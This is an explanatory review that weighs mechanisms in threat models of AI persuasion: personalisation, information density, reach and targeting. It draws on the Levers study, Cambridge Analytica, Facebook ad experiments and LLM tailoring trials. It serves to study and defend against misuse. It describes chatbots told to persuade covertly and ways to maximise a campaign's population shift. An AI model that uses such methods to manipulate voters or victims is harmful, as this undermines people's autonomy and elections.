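# Overrated and underrated mechanisms in AI manipulation threat models

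## What makes a mechanism overrated or underrated?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can argue or converse on almost any subject. Plenty of this persuasion is welcome, as when someone asks a chatbot to help them stick to a diet, but the same ability could help someone swing an election, recruit for a cult or defraud a pensioner. Governments and AI companies try to anticipate such misuse by writing threat models, which describe who might misuse a system, by what means, against whom and with what harm. One threat model might describe a foreign government using many chatbots that pose as neighbours to manipulate voters in a few close districts.

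The disagreement is about the means. After the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election, widely publicised claims held that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swayed voters with messages tailored to each of them. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that such tailoring has been a recurrent worry since. But in the largest experiment so far, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), giving chatbots information about the people they were talking to made them less than one point more persuasive on a 100-point scale, while instructing them to pack the conversation with facts added more than two points.

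That result has not ended the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some researchers stress the outsized power of AI-driven personalization while others find little or no effect, and they interpret their own data as showing an effect that is real but small compared with the alternatives. Their July 2025 preprint presented the ranking as "contrary to popular concerns", but the accepted manuscript drops that phrase. A mechanism can therefore work and still get more attention than it deserves. Whether it is overrated depends on how one defines it and what one compares it with.

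### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines "persuasion" as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes threats of violence. The paper distinguishes two forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts for deciding quickly) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a type of manipulation.

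This definition doesn't require the machine to intend anything. Susser and colleagues had earlier defined manipulation as intentional and covert, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues consider how an output is likely to affect the person who reads it. They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body.

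Manipulation does what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, because it damages a person's autonomy whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but both can do outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone excellent reasons to eat better, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

Conversations full of factual claims look like rational persuasion, and they are if the claims are true and fairly chosen. If some claims are false, the conversation is partly manipulation, even when nobody meant to lie. An attacker who uses accurate but cherry-picked figures to talk parents out of a vaccine has done outcome harm whether or not the conversation counts as manipulation. A threat model that covered only psychological trickery would miss much of this.

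Early lists of mechanisms leaned towards psychology. El-Sayed and colleagues list six: trust and rapport, human-like traits, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and changes to the way a choice appears. Personalisation covers six features of AI models, including adaptation to a user's psychometric profile. Neither the amount of information nor repetition has its own entry. They offered the list as a starting point and included only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in the existing literature, so the gaps partly reflect what researchers had studied by early 2024. In their view, personalisation does little process harm alone but becomes dangerous when it amplifies other mechanisms, for instance when a manipulator aims frightening messages at someone prone to anxiety.

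### Targeting, tailoring and profiling

"Personalization" covers several operations, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another. Targeting means choosing who receives a message. A party that posts one leaflet about pensions to every household with someone over 65 is targeting. Microtargeting uses personal data to target small groups or individuals. Tailoring means changing a message's content to fit its recipient, so that a retired nurse reads about hospitals and a retired builder about housing. Psychographic profiling means inferring personality traits or values from data about a person, in order to target or tailor messages.

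A persuader can do any of these without the others. The pensions leaflet involves no tailoring. A chatbot that talks to whoever opens the app and adapts to what they type tailors without targeting. A firm could also profile a million people correctly and gain nothing, because tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages.

An invented example shows how much that condition matters. Half of an electorate is anxious and half is calm. Message A moves anxious voters by 6 points and calm voters by 4, while message B moves anxious voters by 3 and calm voters by 5. Sending A to everyone produces an average shift of 5 points. Sending each group its better message produces 5.5, so perfect profiling adds half a point. If the profiles are wrong for a quarter of each group, anxious voters move by 5.25 on average and calm voters by 4.75. The overall shift is then 5 points,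 the same as the campaign would get by sending A to everyone with no data on individual voters.

### Three meanings of volume

"Volume" is just as ambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the Hackenburg study with several universities. Its *How do AI models persuade?* attributes the larger gains to "the sheer volume of fact-checkable claims". Here "volume" means information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. A hurried reader could mistake the finding for evidence that flooding social media works.

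Content volume is the number of separate messages, posts or pages in circulation. Repetition is the same person meeting the same claim more than once. A chatbot that makes 25 different claims to one person in nine minutes has high information density, but it adds only one conversation to content volume and involves no repetition. A network of fake accounts that posts one slogan 50,000 times has enormous content volume and almost no information density. It can achieve repetition only through exposure, meaning that people see the posts.

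Part of the confusion comes from throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces per unit of time, which AI raises enormously. Higher throughput can increase either information density or content volume. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce large quantities of information almost instantly during a conversation. Their argument is about density, so it gives no reason to expect that a thousand mediocre articles will change anyone's mind.

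Repetition needs its own evidence too, and such evidence is expensive. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a single short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also estimated that an experiment able to detect how several doses of partisan media add up would need an unrealistic number of respondents. (Even that would be a test of repeated exposure to a slant, which is a looser thing than hearing one claim again.)

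### How researchers express an effect

Most experiments report effects in percentage points (pp). If people who talk to a persuasive chatbot rate their agreement with a policy at 58 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a control group averages 50, the effect is 8pp. Effects on actions are reported in the same unit. If 13 in 100 treated people sign a petition and 10 in 100 untreated people do, the effect is 3pp. These averages don't show how the effect is distributed across people. An 8pp shift in agreement could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

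Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SD) because their scales differ. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. If answers in the chatbot example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 8-point effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. On a 1 to 7 scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.48 between groups is an effect of the same size (0.48 ÷ 1.5 = 0.32 SD).

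A third habit is reporting relative figures, which sound larger than absolute ones. If a change in method raises a chatbot's effect from 8 to 10 percentage points, the chatbot is "25% more persuasive", but it moves the average listener by two more points.

### The yardstick

Effects per person are still only part of what a planner needs to know. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the point in its title: the mass impact of digital content depends on how persuasive a message is per person and also on how many people it reaches. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the easy part and the capture of attention the hard one. Effects also fade, which adds a third factor:

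population shift = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

The last term refers to the date that matters to the attacker, such as polling day. A second line takes account of the fact that propaganda is older than computers:

uplift = population shift with AI − population shift the attacker could achieve without AI

Suppose a campaign gets 1% of an electorate to talk politics with its chatbot, each conversation moves people by 10pp on average, and 40% of the change survives until the vote. The population shift is 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04pp. If the same money could have paid for human canvassers to reach 0.25% of voters and persuade them equally well, the campaign would have achieved a 0.01pp shift without AI, so the uplift from AI is 0.03pp.

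A mechanism is overrated if threat models give it more weight than its contribution to this product warrants, and underrated if they give it less. In the example, tailoring that adds half a point to each conversation raises the population shift from 0.04pp to 0.042pp. Doubling the number of people who talk to the chatbot instead raises it to 0.08pp.

Hackenburg and colleagues rightly point out that even small effects can have important consequences at scale. But scale multiplies the effect of every mechanism equally, so it can make a weak mechanism worth worrying about without moving it up the ranking. If a half-point gain from tailoring becomes important once a system reaches ten million people, a two-point gain from something else is four times as important at that scale.

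The three factors also depend on one another, so an estimate of a mechanism's contribution has to include its effect on all three. Tailored messages might increase reach by holding people's attention better. Dense argument might reduce it, since few people volunteer for a long and demanding political discussion. The contribution also depends on the population. If an attacker needs only the undecided voters of one district, the calculation should cover only those voters, and good targeting will then look more valuable than it does across a whole country.

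The formula doesn't suit some harms. A swindler needs only one victim with savings, and an average across a population is almost useless for estimating that risk. The formula also leaves out process harm, which a manipulative system can do to people even when their opinions end up the same as before.

### The design of the Levers study

Much of the evidence on the middle factor comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study is usually described as having 76,977 participants, but that figure is the sum of the three experiments and counts some people more than once. The study included 42,357 different people. They talked to 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the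 most advanced in May 2025.

Each participant first wrote a few sentences to show they could manage a written conversation, then received one of 707 political stances at random. One stance was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions about the stance on a 0 to 100 scale and explained their view in their own words. They then talked with the model for two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The model had instructions to persuade them without revealing that aim. Afterward, participants answered the same three questions again.

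Most of the control group also chatted with an AI, but about cats, dogs, phones or working from home. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for people's initial ratings. This comparison guards against counting a change as persuasion when it came only from answering the same question twice.

The model was also randomly given one of eight prompts, each with a different instruction: present facts and evidence, tell stories, listen at length before arguing (a technique called deep canvassing), point to what other people think, appeal to the person's moral values, argue like a debater, mix all of these, or just be as persuasive as possible. In the second and third experiments, the researchers added persuasion post-training, which makes a finished model more persuasive by training it further or by selecting among its answers. In the selection version,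 a second model scored at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

About half of the persuasive conversations used personal data. In the first experiment, the model got the participant's initial rating and written explanation; the later two added age, gender, education, party, ideology and similar details. The data included no personality test, and the models never chose whom to talk to, so the comparison tests tailoring but not psychographic profiling or targeting. Most of the prompts also told every model to respond to what the participant said, whether or not it had personal data, so the comparison only measures the value of having that data before the conversation starts.

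To measure information density, the researchers had GPT-4o identify every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87. However, the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts may change a conversation's tone and structure as well as its density, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than any estimate of the effect of one extra claim.

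The first experiment followed up with participants after a month, which gives some indication of how long the change lasts. The study can't measure reach, because the researchers paid everyone to take part.

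## Did psychological and demographic targeting work before language models?

Political campaigns sorted voters by age, district and party long before they had chatbots. In the 2010s, people began to claim that computers could infer personality from online behavior and that messages tailored to personality would be far more persuasive. There is decent evidence that computers can infer personality this way, but the evidence for the persuasive advantage depends heavily on what the tailored message is compared with.

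### From Facebook likes to Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the best-known evidence that Facebook likes reveal a lot about users. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* summarises their method. They started with a table showing which users had liked which of 55,000 things. They reduced it to 100 components using singular value decomposition, a statistical technique that finds likes that tend to go together. They then used each user's scores on those components to predict the user's characteristics.

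Later researchers measured how accurate such predictions are. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies. The correlations between digital traces and personality ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, on a scale where 0 means guesswork and 1 means perfect prediction.

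A correlation of 0.40 is respectable for psychology, but it's a poor basis for sorting individuals. A firm using such a prediction to split people into more and less extraverted halves would place roughly 63% of them correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the invented example of anxious and calm voters, profiling stopped helping once a quarter of the profiles were wrong. With 37% wrong, a campaign that relied on its profiles would do worse than one that sent its better message to everyone.

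Cambridge Analytica built its sales pitch on this kind of prediction. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told audiences in 2016 that the firm had thousands of pieces of data on every American adult and had modelled their personalities. In 2018 newspapers reported that the firm had used a personality quiz to obtain data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to this but had friends who took the quiz. Kosinski had no part in this and, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he taught, never worked for the firm. But he believed that psychological targeting was effective and had been warning about it for years.

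The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, whose office enforces data protection law, investigated the firm and wrote to Parliament with her conclusions in October 2020. She found that it had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available technology, and that much of its data came from ordinary commercial suppliers. Some of its own staff had doubted that its models were accurate and worried about the gap between what it told outsiders and what it could do. Denham also found no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data.

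These findings are better evidence about Cambridge Analytica than about whether tailoring works. Denham investigated the use of personal data and did not test whether the firm's ads changed anyone's vote. A boastful company with mediocre models could still have been using a method that works when done more skillfully.

### Three advertising campaigns on Facebook

The best evidence that psychological targeting works is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three real advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people and reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when the ads matched people's personalities.

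Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes, but not by their personality. The researchers had a database of millions of users' likes and their scores on a 100-question personality test, and used it to find the likes most typical of each trait. Liking the science fiction series "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. They then bought ads aimed at people with those likes.

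One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and some for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. A twelve-day campaign for a crossword app had the same design but used openness to experience, a trait that separates people who like novelty from people who prefer the familiar. The last campaign was for a bubble-shooting game that the company already advertised to fans of similar games. Those fans were rather introverted, so the researchers compared the game's usual slogan ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?").

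The following rates come from the paper's counts of people reached and of purchases or installs.

| Product and audience | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, matching ad | Same, other ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |
| Bubble game, fans of similar games | 374 | 324 |

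The famous 50% increase in purchases comes from the beauty campaign. Averaged over both audiences, matching ads produced about 15 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ads about 10. That is a relative increase of 54%, or an absolute increase of 0.005 percentage points. The retailer got one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women who saw a matching ad instead of a mismatched one. Matching had no effect on clicks, with about 0.33% of women clicking either way.

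The 40% comes from the crossword campaign, where 1.5% of people clicked on matching ads and 1.1% on mismatched ones. Installs rose from 0.51% to 0.66% with matching ads. In the game campaign, the gentler slogan raised clicks from 0.56% to 0.73% and installs from 0.32% to 0.37%.

The relative figure is useful to a shop. The beauty campaign spent about £1,900 on matching ads and about the same on mismatched ads, and it paid about £8 per purchase with the matching ads and £13 with the mismatched ones. Someone who wants to shift an electorate cares about the absolute figure, although voting is different enough from buying make-up that neither figure carries over directly to elections.

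A bigger problem with the 54% is that it compares matched ads with mismatched ones, and no advertiser would deliberately show people the wrong ad. An advertiser without personality data would show everyone the same ad, ideally the better one. In the beauty campaign that was the introvert ad, which produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women across both audiences. Matching produced 15.1, so the gain from profiling was 11%, and even that depends on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts, which could be due to chance.

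In the crossword campaign, the ad for people low in openness did better with both audiences, although its lead among people high in openness was too small to be statistically reliable. A company that showed this ad to everyone would have done at least as well as one that profiled its customers. (Picking the best ad after seeing the results makes it look slightly better than it is, but a real advertiser could find it with a cheap trial.) The bubble game campaign did compare the tailored ad with an ordinary one, but everyone in it belonged to the same audience, so it shows only that a new slogan beat the old one with these players. Matz and colleagues offer additional evidence that the new slogan wasn't simply more appealing to everybody.

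Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a different objection in 2018, which was that the researchers chose which ads to show to which audience, but Facebook's software chose which members of that audience saw them, aiming for those most likely to respond. The introverts who saw the introvert ad may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the extravert ad, perhaps in how much make-up they usually buy. *The A-B Test Deception* extends this objection to the experiments that advertising platforms offer their customers. These experiments randomly assign which ad a user could see, but the algorithm then determines whether the user sees it, so each ad reaches a different mix of people.

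In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to account for this pattern of results. That seems plausible for the beauty campaign, where each ad sold best to the audience it was meant for. Software that found keener shoppers for one ad would tend to raise that ad's sales in both audiences. To create the observed pattern, it would have had to find keener shoppers only when the ad and audience matched. This is still possible, because the software may learn about each combination of ad and audience separately, and the researchers' control for age can't rule it out.

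The crossword result is less reliable. In the low-openness audience, 18,210 people saw the matching ad and 8,926 saw the other one. Random assignment with equal odds wouldn't produce that imbalance, whether the budget or the algorithm caused it.

Matz and colleagues point out that they judged each person by a single like, so a better profile might have produced larger effects. They also selected likes from the extremes of each trait, which probably increased the effects, since most people are somewhere in the middle. Profiles also become outdated. Liking "Game of Thrones" may have been a good sign of introversion in 2011, the researchers suggest, but a much worse one once everybody was watching it.

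### Tailored political ads

Targeting political ads is harder than targeting make-up ads because a campaign rarely learns whether an ad worked. David Rand of MIT made this point about an experiment he ran in 2022 with Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and others. The experiment compared tailored ads with the strategy a sensible campaign would otherwise use.

*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, describes an experiment with two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people took part in a trial of video ads about two policies, an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. Each person in the treatment groups watched one ad, and a control group got only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase,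 which had more than 5,000 participants, some people saw the ad that had done best overall, others saw a random ad, and others saw the ad that the model predicted would work best on them, based on one to four personal characteristics.

Choosing which ad to show someone by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. This is the strongest result in favour of tailoring before language models, because the best single ad is the right baseline. The 70% is a relative increase, however, so the absolute gain could still be small.

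But the advantage wasn't dependable. It appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was even smaller in a second experiment that used personal data to choose which policy to talk to each person about. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. Rand was referring to this "micro" part when he said, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works."

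This matters for threat models because party affiliation is rarely secret. An attacker who wants to show one ad to Republicans and another to Democrats could largely do so by posting in partisan groups, without stolen data or a personality model.

One study suggests that targeting a second characteristic can help. *The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) found that Dutch voters reacted best to ads that fitted both their party and the issues they cared about. But Chu measured how interesting, informative and persuasive people found the ads, not whether the ads changed their minds. Chu also recorded the online ads that voters received before the 2021 Dutch election. These often matched neither their party nor their concerns, so targeting in practice was cruder than the theory assumed.

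An earlier and larger set of experiments seems to contradict the 70% figure. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked everyone about the candidates. This produced 59 experiments with the same design.

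On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect on voting intentions from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded to similar degrees, and so did people inside and outside the battleground states. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, which was the only sign that matching ads to audiences helped. Republicans showed no such preference for their own side's ads. Coppock and colleagues concluded that expensive efforts to target or tailor ads "require careful consideration".

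The effects varied between groups, so their phrase "small regardless of context" doesn't mean "the same for everyone". The estimated standard deviation of the effects on favourability was 0.07 points between experiments. It rose to 0.15 points, three times the average effect, once the researchers divided people by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state. The two studies may therefore not conflict, because when the average ad achieves almost nothing, a tiny absolute improvement from tailoring can look like a big relative one.

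A misprint also made the effects look more uniform than the data suggest. The published article gives a p-value of 0.96 for a test of whether effects on voting differed between groups of people, which would mean no sign of a difference. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the correct value as 0.0961. This still misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none of the eight listed errors changes the article's conclusions, but with the corrected value, whether the effects differed is a much more open question.

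Coppock and colleagues didn't measure personality or moral values, so they can't rule out that ads written for particular personalities would work better. They also measured the effect of one additional ad on people who had already lived through months of campaigning, and they say their data can't show what a whole campaign achieves.

These political experiments all tested which ad to show each person in an audience that researchers had already recruited, so they didn't measure the value of choosing whom to reach. That choice is essential for some messages. An ad that discourages people from voting would lose its sponsor votes if it went to everyone, so it has to reach mainly the other side's supporters.

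*Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of these ads in the 2016 presidential election. Undisclosed sponsors aimed the ads heavily at specific demographic groups, and people who saw them were less likely to vote than people who didn't. The ads weren't randomly assigned, so the people who saw them may have been less likely to vote anyway. Still, the case for taking demographic targeting seriously is stronger for voter suppression than for ordinary persuasion, and it doesn't depend on psychographic profiling.

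### Laboratory studies of matching

Confidence in microtargeting has persisted despite these results. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, still describe its persuasive benefits as "well-established". Many psychology experiments do support this view. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, pooled 702 of them, with a total of 206,482 participants.

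Experiments have tested motivational matching, which means fitting a message to someone's goals, values or needs. For example, a charity might stress networking to volunteers who want a career and good works to those who want to help. The average effect was a correlation of r = 0.20 between getting the matched message and being persuaded. That is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Other kinds of matching, such as fitting a message to someone's age, usually have less than half the effect.

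However, the average combines different kinds of comparison. Matched messages had an advantage of 0.30 over messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only 0.17 over generic ones. How experimenters established people's motives also seemed to matter. The advantage was 0.22 when they created the motive, for instance by putting people in a particular frame of mind, 0.17 when they measured it directly, and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, though the difference between measuring and inferring could be chance. An online persuader who has only traces of people's behaviour must infer their motives, and the relevant comparison is between its tailored messages and generic ones.

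Some of the apparent benefit of matching a message to its audience comes from the harm done by mismatched messages. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the two effects in two experiments. In one, 689 Americans read about an imaginary volunteer organisation, and messages that clashed with their reasons for volunteering put them off. In the other, with 1,101 people, showing liberals an appeal to conservative values, or conservatives an appeal to liberal ones, hurt persuasion more than a matching appeal helped it. A persuader who isn't sure of someone's politics may therefore do best with a neutral message. The harm from mismatching also explains why comparing matched with mismatched ads, as the beauty campaign did, makes profiling look so useful.

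Even an r of 0.14 is equivalent to nearly 0.3 standard deviations, much bigger than anything Coppock and colleagues found. Their average ad moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is less than 0.1 standard deviations unless almost everyone gave the same answer. It would be odd if improving a message had several times the effect of showing it to people at all.

The settings probably explain much of this. Nearly two thirds of the matching experiments used students. Matching worked better for consumer products than for health, and better in the short term. In 2016, by contrast, Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton for months. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, may also have contributed. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign of it overall, but their plots suggested some upward bias in the experiments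 most important to the case for tailoring, which tested whether different people respond to different messages.

The results also vary so much that a persuader can't rely on the average. In most of the analyses by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, the likely range for a new experiment's result included negative effects, so matching could backfire. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found the same problem in 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The option that was better on average typically had an advantage of about r = 0.10, and it could easily do worse in a new case. Specifying several conditions under which an option was supposed to work didn't fix this, yet tailoring assumes that persuaders can specify such conditions for each person.

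### The arithmetic of matching

A simple formula shows why the gains tend to be small. Suppose a campaign has several messages and wants to give each group of people the one that works best on them. Compared with giving everyone the same message, it gains about

gain ≈ s × c(k) × r

Here s is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects within a group. If all the messages work equally well on extraverts, s is zero for extraverts and there is nothing to gain by choosing among the messages. The number of messages is k, and c(k) is how far the best of k messages typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is calculated as the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. The term r is the correlation between the campaign's estimates of the effects and the true effects. It is included because the message that looks best in a trial does so partly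 by chance, and that part of its advantage won't carry over to the real campaign.

If s is 0.5 percentage points and r is 0.5, then with five messages c is 1.16 and the gain is 0.5 × 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.29, or about 0.3 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, though five is a realistic number of messages. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, simulated a targeted campaign with five ads against Joe Biden.

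The formula assumes that effects follow a normal distribution and that every message has the same average effect across the whole population. The second assumption favours tailoring, because some messages work better than others on nearly everyone, as the crossword ad for people low in openness seems to have done, and a campaign can find these without any personal data. US campaigns routinely look for them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) argues that broad appeals can shift public attitudes on climate policy without showing different people different sides of the message.

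The gain from matching depends heavily on s, and the right value for s is uncertain. Coppock and colleagues estimated that effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If matching could exploit all of that variation, it would gain 1.2 points, more than the average ad achieved. But the standard deviation was about 2 points whether or not they divided people into groups, which suggests that most of the variation was between better and worse ads. Dividing people into groups did increase the variation in effects on opinions of the candidates, so tailoring had more potential there.

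The gain grows slowly as a campaign writes more messages. With ten messages, c rises to 1.54 and the gain to about 0.4 points. With a hundred, c is 2.51 and the gain is about 0.6 points, assuming the campaign can still estimate every effect just as well. Language models have made it almost free to write a hundred versions of an ad, but the campaign still has to find out which version works on whom.

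That takes a lot of people. Suppose they answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. To reach r = 0.5, the campaign needs about 830 people for each combination of message and group, or 8,300 people for five messages and two groups. If it divides the same 8,300 people by four yes-or-no characteristics instead of one, it has 16 groups and only about 100 people per combination. That lowers r to 0.2 and the gain from 0.29 to 0.12 points. To restore the original gain, the messages' effects would have to vary more within the finer groups, with an s of about 0.8 points instead of 0.5. A statistical model that uses data from similar groups can reduce the loss, but the trade-off remains. This may be why Tappin's team found no benefit from additional characteristics even with 23,000 people in their trial.

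The gain shrinks further if the campaign has to infer personality from online behaviour. Suppose it runs its trial on people who have taken a personality test, and so learns which messages suit extraverts and introverts with r = 0.5. It then has to guess from voters' likes whether they are extraverts or introverts, and with a correlation of 0.40 it guesses right 63% of the time. Since the messages are equally good on average, one that works better than average on extraverts works worse than average on introverts by the same amount. The 37% of guesses that are wrong therefore cancel the gain from an equal number of right ones, leaving only 26% of the gain. This reduces it from 0.29 percentage points to about 0.08.

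## Does a language model persuade better when it knows about its audience?

A campaign that tailored its ads in 2016 had to write every version by hand, so it could produce only a few. A language model can write a different message for every reader, or hold a different conversation with each, at almost no extra cost. The first experiments on whether this makes tailoring more effective appeared in 2024, and their results seemed to conflict.

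### The first experiments

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no reliable benefit from tailoring messages to their readers. They used GPT-4, then the best publicly available model. In the experiment, 8,587 Americans gave ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words arguing for one of four political positions. The message was generic, tailored by GPT-4 to between one and nine of the reader's characteristics, or tailored to characteristics the reader didn't have. A control group read nothing. The table shows how much each kind of message raised agreement, in percentage points.

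| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though this could be chance. The reported p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the data are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Tailored messages led only on digital privacy, where messages tailored to false data did equally well. Telling GPT-4 more characteristics of its audience made no reliable difference either.

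Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for most people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe or reduced them to stereotypes. If so, better models could gain more from the same data.

Two other teams tailored messages to personality and reported gains. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), ChatGPT rewrote real political ads in two versions, one for people high in openness to experience and one for people low in it. About 800 British participants rated how persuasive they found ten of these ads. For each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and person, ratings fell by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The effect was more than twice as large for the original Facebook ads (0.07 to 0.08 points), and too small to be statistically significant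 when the older GPT-3 rewrote the ads.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. The prompts were very simple, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". People high in extraversion or openness tended to prefer ads tailored to that trait. Tailoring ads to conscientiousness had this effect only sometimes, and tailoring them to agreeableness never did. Tailoring exercise messages to whether people focus on achieving gains or avoiding harm had no significant effect. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality made no detectable difference.

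These gains are hard to compare with the result from Hackenburg and Margetts because the baseline was different. Simchon's team, and Matz's team in six of its seven studies, had no generic message and instead compared messages written for one type of person with messages written for another. As in the beauty campaign on Facebook, the measured gain from tailoring therefore includes the harm that a badly matched message does.

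### "When" or "if"

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter arguing that the question is when AI can improve personalized persuasion, not whether it can. The negative result didn't surprise them because they thought GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough and had only "simple sociodemographics" to work with instead of rich psychological data.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) conceded that their experiment didn't rule out that AI could improve tailoring, and that GPT-4 had tailored the messages only slightly. Readers of tailored messages were about four percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal to someone somewhat like them. But they called the complaint about demographics "puzzling", because party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns have this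 information about voters but rarely have personality scores. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument about data, at least for elections. Teeny and Matz are right that one negative experiment can't rule out gains elsewhere, but knowing that personalization sometimes works helps an attacker only if the attacker can predict in which cases it will. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) try to organise the search for those cases by classifying studies by choices such as the source and type of personal data. Teeny still expects psychological data to work better than demographics, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), but warns that too much personalization could backfire if people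 find it creepy.

### Debates with GPT-4

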